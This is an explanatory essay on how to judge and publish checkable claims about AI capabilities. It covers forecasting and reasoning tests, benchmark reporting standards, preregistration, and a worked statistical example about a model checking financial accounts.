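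AI hurricane forecasts have passed a prospective test against a strong baseline. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and now ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) compares that model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% five days ahead, and their strength about as well. The comparison stops just before the usual peak of the season, but the model also ranked first in 2025, so a single lucky year is unlikely to explain the result.

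Other claims hold up only in part. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it, so outside evidence matters. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks. The model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend. But it was unclear how much practical advantage the model gave in finding flaws.

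The second ability is harder to measure. A tester can see whether an attack works, but judging a list of newly found flaws requires knowing what older models or human experts would have found with the same time and money. "Hacking ability" covers both abilities, so it would be inaccurate to call the announcement either "confirmed" or "overhyped."

### When people said that AI could not do it

Claims about what AI can't do also rest on tests, and they have often failed for similar reasons. In June 2025 Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to write out every move. They did well with a few disks, but their accuracy fell to zero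 above a certain number of disks. Many readers took this as proof that the models could not really reason.

Alex Lawsen replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed Anthropic's model Claude Opus as his co-author. He pointed out that the models had failed some of the larger puzzles about ferrying people across a river because those puzzles had no solution. He also argued that long answers hit output limits. When he asked models for a program that would solve a 15-disk tower, they wrote one. Lawsen later said the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes.

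Some of his objections are stronger than others. Including impossible puzzles was an error, but the models had already failed on small river puzzles that do have solutions. Output limits can't explain all the failures, since models often stopped long before reaching them. And writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, so it shows little about reasoning on a new problem.

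The scoring is a better reason to doubt the broad conclusion. Solving a tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and a single wrong move counts as failure. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.999¹⁰²³) of completing the 1,023 moves needed for ten disks. With 15 disks it needs 32,767 moves and will practically never succeed. A score of zero can therefore come from a small error rate on each step. The experiment showed that reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out long solutions without tools, which does not mean they could not reason. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 17 months later.

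Some findings that AI models could not do a task were accurate but soon out of date. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on the six problems of that year's US Mathematical Olympiad soon after the contest. In the first version of the paper, published in March, every model scored below 5% on average. In July, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The contests were different and the new models were not yet public, but anyone who assumed that March's models showed the limits of the technology would not have predicted the July result.

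Poor instructions can also hide an ability a model already has. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) added the words "Let's think step by step" to school mathematics problems from the benchmark GSM8K, and the same model's score rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Newer models usually work through problems in steps without being told to, but they still do better with the right tools and enough time. Anyone reporting that a model failed should therefore say how hard the testers tried to help it succeed.

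Other denials were not based on tests. Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* examines statements by Zitron, a widely quoted critic of the AI industry. In December 2024 Zitron said that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". The Olympiad results alone contradict the second statement. The essay is hostile and covers only one person, so it is weak evidence of how sceptics do in general. Luu is about as harsh on optimists, though. In an earlier review he found that the futurist Ray Kurzweil, widely credited with getting 86% of a set of predictions right, had got only 7% right.

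### Whether the comparison is fair

People who know this record disagree about what it means for AI. Some consider the social media failures a direct warning. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to this view in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, which they wrote before the results of 2025 and 2026. Their essay is mainly about researchers who use machine learning to make discoveries, and they use AI in their own work.

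They argue that the causes of error are still in place. Researchers who expect AI to work keep adjusting a model that does badly but rarely look for mistakes in one that does well. The inflated result then becomes the standard that others have to beat, so an honest study with a lower score may never get published. Corrections also spread slowly. After a paper fails to replicate, only 3% of the articles that cite it mention the failure. Outsiders often can't check the work either. Researchers promised in 1,800 papers to share their data on request, but did not do so for 93% of them. They see the failures with tweets and search queries as an early case of researchers trusting patterns they did not understand, rather than the result of a special defect in that data, and they think larger models make this mistake easier.

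On a narrower view, the record gives reason to doubt only some kinds of claim. The failures were mostly predictions about people, such as how they will vote or what they will pay for shares. Researchers had few outcomes to learn from, used a stand-in for what they wanted to measure, and could not tell from any single prediction whether the method was sound. A proof, a working program or a randomised trial does not have these weaknesses. By this argument, the AI claims that most resemble the old election studies are those about simulated voters and trading agents, and those are also the claims that have done badly in live tests or whose results have shrunk on data from after the model's cut-off date.

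These kinds of claim are hard to tell apart. The Erdős claim was about mathematics, where anyone can check a proof, but it went wrong because nobody checked whether the proofs were new. Results on coding benchmarks also seem easy to check, but OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. It matters whether someone can check the whole claim, including words such as "new" and "faster", not what subject it is about.

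Others think the comparison is misleading. The evidence for predictions from tweet counts was all statistical, but a user can watch an AI system write a program or translate a letter and judge the result without knowing statistics. Models also improve quickly, so a correct debunking can be out of date within months. People who learned from Google Flu Trends to distrust impressive announcements would have been wrong about the Riemann proof. Habitual disbelief can also do harm, since a hospital that ignored the mammography trial would go on missing cancers it could have found.

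This argument is strong for claims that a system can do something at least once, but much weaker for claims about how often it succeeds, because the developer chooses which demonstration to show. If a robot completes a task once in ten tries on average, 30 attempts give the developer a 96% chance of recording at least one success. Personal experience can also mislead. In METR's first trial, software developers felt faster with AI but worked more slowly.

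Much of the disagreement therefore comes from people having different claims in mind. People thinking of proofs and people thinking of forecasts can both be right about their own examples. The narrower view fits the evidence best because it explains why a proof could settle a question in a day, while the heart disease study is still open to argument after a replication.

But the three sides also disagree about a factual question, how often AI claims hold up, and the existing examples can't settle it. The systematic review mostly covered studies that researchers had chosen to publish. Kapoor and Narayanan's list includes only reviews that found errors, Luu picked a critic with a poor record, and the Riemann proof is well known because it succeeded. A fair count would start with every capability claim that a group of developers made in, say, one month. Someone would write down what would confirm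 or refute each claim, then check all of them a year later, including the forgotten ones.

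## Write a claim that others can check

Critics of the German tweet count and the Twitter mood study lacked details that the original researchers could have published. Many AI results lack similar details. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined public records of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. Developers may have published some settings in places the database does not cover, but a reader would have to know where to look.

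### A procedure for the publisher

The order of these steps matters, because several of them are impossible once the results are in.

1. *Write the claim.* Name the system, the task, the cases and the comparison, and state what result would make the claim false.
2. *Choose the comparison.* Include the cheapest method that people already use. If the claim mentions experts, decide who they are, what they earn and how much time they get.
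3. *Separate practice tasks from test tasks.* Adjust the instructions and settings on the practice tasks only. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes failure to do this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Its rule of thumb is to keep 20% to 30% of the tasks for the final score. With 40 tasks that leaves only 8 to 12, so a small test needs practice tasks from elsewhere.
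4. *Set the number of test tasks.* Base it on the smallest difference that would matter to a user.
5. *Trace the answers.* Record when each one became public and what the model can open during the test.
6. *Register the plan.* Post it with a date where outsiders can find it.
7. *Run the test and keep everything.* This includes the model version, the settings, the code and the full transcripts. Have someone mark a sample of answers without knowing which system wrote them.
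8. *Publish every planned result.* Add the confidence intervals, the number of versions tried, any departures from the plan, and who paid.
9. *Compare the announcement with the claim from step 1.* The person who writes the headline is often not the one who ran the test. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, argue that nobody in machine learning research has to answer for promised benefits that fail to appear. Naming a person who will correct the announcement if necessary would help.

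### What the existing standards require

Several groups have written standards that cover parts of this procedure. *REFORMS*, by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023; published in a journal in 2024), is a checklist for science that uses machine learning, such as the studies of civil war. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), covers the reports that developers publish with new models, so far only for benchmarks of chemical and biological dangers. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, describes how to plan and register a test of any AI system.

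Governments have also issued voluntary guidance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, released a draft in January 2026 and described it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The international network, which represents nine countries and the European Union, built its own guidance on that draft.

| Standard | Main requirements | Intended users | Basis for expecting better reports |
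|---|---|---|---|
| REFORMS, by Kapoor and colleagues | 32 items, including the population the claim covers, checks for leakage, and code that reproduces the results | Researchers, referees and journals | Checklists have improved reporting in other fields |
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | 28 criteria, including a sample question, the model version, the number of runs and a human comparison | Developers and outside readers of their reports | Advice from 23 experts and trial scoring of existing reports |
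| PREP-Eval, by Carro and colleagues | Goals, design and plan before the test, and reasons for any later changes | Anyone testing AI, especially small and medium-sized teams | Registration has reduced false positives in other sciences |
| Draft guidance from NIST | Practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results | Technical staff who test AI | CAISI's experience of testing models |
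| Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Separate practice data, full records, and automatic graders checked against people | Outside evaluators | The experience of its members |

The last column is the weak point because none of its entries shows that reports improved after people adopted the standard. STREAM comes closest to a proper test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied it to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard existed. Of 23 criteria (some of the 28 are alternatives to each other), at least one report fully met eight and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the other seven, which include giving concrete conditions under which its conclusions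 would be wrong.

Someone could now score the same companies' newer reports. Higher scores would be encouraging, although new laws or customer pressure could also have caused them. All three researchers helped write STREAM, so it would be better if someone else did the scoring.

One of their examples shows why such details matter. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which each question had one right answer. The test's makers recommend a harder version, where a model must pick all the right answers. When they ran it, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader who saw only the first result and didn't know that OpenAI had used the easier version would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1.

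McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can meet the STREAM standard even if the test it describes is badly flawed, as long as readers get enough information to see the flaws. Many claims that make headlines also fall outside both STREAM and REFORMS. For example, a company's claim that its model does office work as well as people is not a scientific study of the kind REFORMS covers, and has nothing to do with biological weapons. PREP-Eval could cover it, but only if the company chose to use it.

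### Registering the test in advance

Registration exposes choices that researchers make after they know the result, which were the main weakness of the German election study. It also reduces selective reporting, as long as the register is public and includes plans that never led to a published result. Otherwise a developer could register ten tests and report only one.

In a good plan, evaluators state beforehand what each possible score would mean. In a sample text by McCaslin and colleagues, a score below 60%, the level of people with only a science degree, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems. A higher score would be only weak evidence that it has the skill, and would lead to more tests. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, tied ranges of possible results in its plan to specific statements in its own abstract.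 A company could tie possible results to its headline in the same way.

Evaluators can have good reasons to change a plan, for example when a task turns out to have two right answers. Carro and colleagues allow this if the evaluators record and explain the change.

The main drawback of registering a study is the time it takes. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), researchers who register their studies report more stress and longer projects but still recommend the practice. The same paper reports that AI conferences and journals do not require it. In the database of Reuel and colleagues, none of the 635 benchmarks had a link to a registered plan. Some unlinked plans may exist, but registration is clearly not yet routine.

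Registration doesn't solve the problem of leaked answers. It also can't turn a poor test into a good one, a point that *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* makes about construct validity. If a company registers a plan to measure a model's medical skill with multiple-choice questions, the result will still only show how well the model answers multiple-choice questions. The paper also warns that fixing the type of model in advance can be needlessly restrictive when the only aim is to predict well.

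### What the other safeguards cost

| Safeguard | Fault it addresses | Fault it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private test tasks | Leaked answers | Faulty tasks, which outsiders cannot see | Readers have to trust whoever keeps the tasks |
| Outside replication with model access | Mistakes and flattering settings | Flaws in the test itself, if the outsiders reuse it | Time, money and access to the exact version |
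| Published transcripts | Cheating and faulty grading | Test runs that the developer left out | Reveals the tasks, and sometimes dangerous details |
| Independent funding | Pressure to report good news | Honest mistakes, and dependence on the developer for access | Somebody else has to pay |

Some of these safeguards conflict. Publishing every transcript reveals the questions, which ruins a private test. One compromise is to publish a sample of the transcripts and give the rest to an outside group that can search them for cheating.

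Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends keeping part of each test private and comparing scores on the private and published parts to detect leaks. The private part has to be large, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. NIST has started a programme that tests models on hidden data, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

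Outside replication is rare. In the database of Reuel and colleagues, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Among 181 groups of scores from more than one organisation, 94 differed by more than 5%, the researchers' threshold. That threshold doesn't account for random error, so chance may explain some of the differences, but a second measurement often differs from the score a reader would have relied on.

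Outsiders with ordinary access to a model can check a score that the developer obtained with the public version. If the developer used a special version or removed the safety filters, outsiders need the same setup. They also need the right to publish a bad result. Some companies have promised more access. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with commitments to outside audits and OpenAI with strong external testing. A sample company framework on METR's website includes independent assessments before and after release.

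A result can be right even if the developer paid for the test. A fixed fee paid before the test removes some of the pressure to please the developer, but a tester who hopes for more work still has a reason to do so. Under the Canadian guidance, evaluators should therefore disclose their relationship with the developer.

### Claims that carry their own proof

Some claims need few of these safeguards. If a company says that its model found the factors of 8,051, anyone can check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. A formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if a model produced one, would be similar because a computer could check it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their checklist is less useful where a result is easy to verify directly.

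Others can check only part of a claim that a model writes working code. Anyone can run a published program and see that it works on the inputs they try, but this doesn't show that it handles unusual inputs, keeps out attackers or will be easy to maintain. Tests that somebody else wrote before the program existed are better evidence than tests written by the model that wrote the program.

A finished product also reveals little about how it was made. To check a claim that a model wrote a program alone, in an hour and for $20, readers need the transcripts and the bill. If the claim is that the model can do this reliably, they also need to see the failed attempts.

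### Secrecy, speed and early warnings

Developers who test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon can't publish the questions. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print its statement in their report. The public then has to trust that body, which is worse than being able to check but better than having only the developer's word. Developers can also publish a sample question with the dangerous parts blacked out. The number of questions and the confidence interval are rarely dangerous to reveal.

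Companies also have a legitimate interest in protecting their training methods and their customers' data. But readers mostly need to know about the test, including how many tasks there were, who the experts were and how many attempts the model had. Disclosing these details gives a competitor little help in building a rival model. A company that won't disclose them can still sell its product without claiming that it outperforms anyone.

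Another objection is that new models come out too quickly for registered tests. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) turns this speed into an advantage. (P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.) The researchers first tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered their final method and a rule for which future models would count. They then tested six models released after that date, with the first as the main test. Because nobody outside the companies could use these models before the registration, the researchers could not have adjusted the method to suit them.

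A developer can likewise register one plan and apply it to each new model. This works less well for the developer's own models, because the developer can try them out before release, so an outsider should choose the test tasks. The plan will also need new tasks once most models can do the old ones.

The most serious objection is that strict standards could delay a warning. Suppose a model breaks into a well-defended test network in 3 of 10 attempts. The 95% interval for its success rate runs from 11% to 60%, which is far too wide for comparing products. But even an 11% success rate is a good reason to warn the people who defend such networks, and it would be irresponsible to wait for another 500 attempts.

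A company should apply the standards to the wording of a warning, not its timing. It can report the same day, "It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and nobody outside the company has checked this." If publicity would help attackers, the company should tell the people at risk first. It should then promise a fuller test by a certain date, because warnings can be wrong or serve as advertising.

Officials don't always have to wait for a launch either. According to IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice call for reports on the risks of models that developers use internally. IAPS also notes that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. That is enough time to repeat a benchmark, though not to run every kind of test.

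### A shorter check for a journalist, buyer or official

Someone with ten minutes can ask five questions:

1. What did the system do, and how many times out of how many?
2. How well did the cheapest alternative do on the same cases?
3. Could the system or its developer have seen the answers?
4. What else did the developer try, and where are those results?
5. Who outside the company has checked the claim, and who paid them?

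The right response to a missing answer depends on the decision. A journalist can print the numbers in place of the adjective and say what the company declined to disclose. A buyer can try the system on 30 past jobs that were never online and compare the results with those of the current method. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft NIST framework for organisations that want to build their own tests. An official responsible for managing a possible danger should ask for the evidence in confidence and not assume that an ability is absent because the proof is incomplete.

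### "Matches experts" on 40 tasks

Suppose a company announces that its model "matches experts" at checking financial accounts. In a footnote, the company reports that the model passed 30 of 40 tasks, or 75% (95% Wilson interval: 60% to 86%). It does not report who the experts were or how they did, so a journalist asks for both.

| Missing fact | The company's answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
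| What was a task? | Find the one error that staff had planted in a small shop's accounts | The claim covers planted errors, not accounting |
| Who were the experts? | Four accountants, with ten tasks each | Four people are too few to represent a profession |
| How did they work? | 20 minutes per task, without their usual software | They might do better at work |
| How did they score? | 31 of 40 | The model scored slightly lower |
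| How many attempts did the model have? | One per task, with a named version | The comparison is fair in this respect |
| Could the answers have leaked? | Staff wrote the accounts after training ended and kept them private | A leak is unlikely |
| Did the company try other setups? | Three, all on separate practice tasks | Choosing the best one did not inflate the score |
| How did ordinary checking software do? | Not tested | Nobody knows whether the model adds anything |
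| How often does the model report errors that are not there? | Not tested, because every set of accounts had an error | Nobody knows whether its warnings are reliable |

The company also shares the result for each task. The model and the accountants both found the error in 23 tasks. Only the model found it in 7, only the accountants in 8, and neither in 2. The model is therefore one task, or 2.5 percentage points, behind. The standard error of that difference is:

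√(7 + 8 − (7 − 8)² / 40) / 40 ≈ 0.097, or 9.7 percentage points

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 21 points worse than the accountants to 16 points better.

A small test can miss a real difference, so finding no significant difference doesn't show that the model matches the experts. With only ten tasks, the company would have been even more likely to find no significant difference. To claim a match, it should decide before the test how large a gap would still count as one. If the model and the accountants kept disagreeing on 15 tasks in 40, it would take about 580 tasks to narrow the interval around the gap to 5 points on each side, or about 145 for 10 points.

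The strongest sentence that the evidence permits is:

> In the company's own test, the model found the planted error in 30 of 40 sets of small-shop accounts (75%, with a 95% interval of 60% to 86%). Four accountants working without software found it in 31. The test was too small to show whether the model is as good as the accountants.

Adding 40 sets of accounts with no errors would be the easiest way to make the result more useful. If the model flags half of them, a shop owner could spend more time checking false alarms than the model saves.
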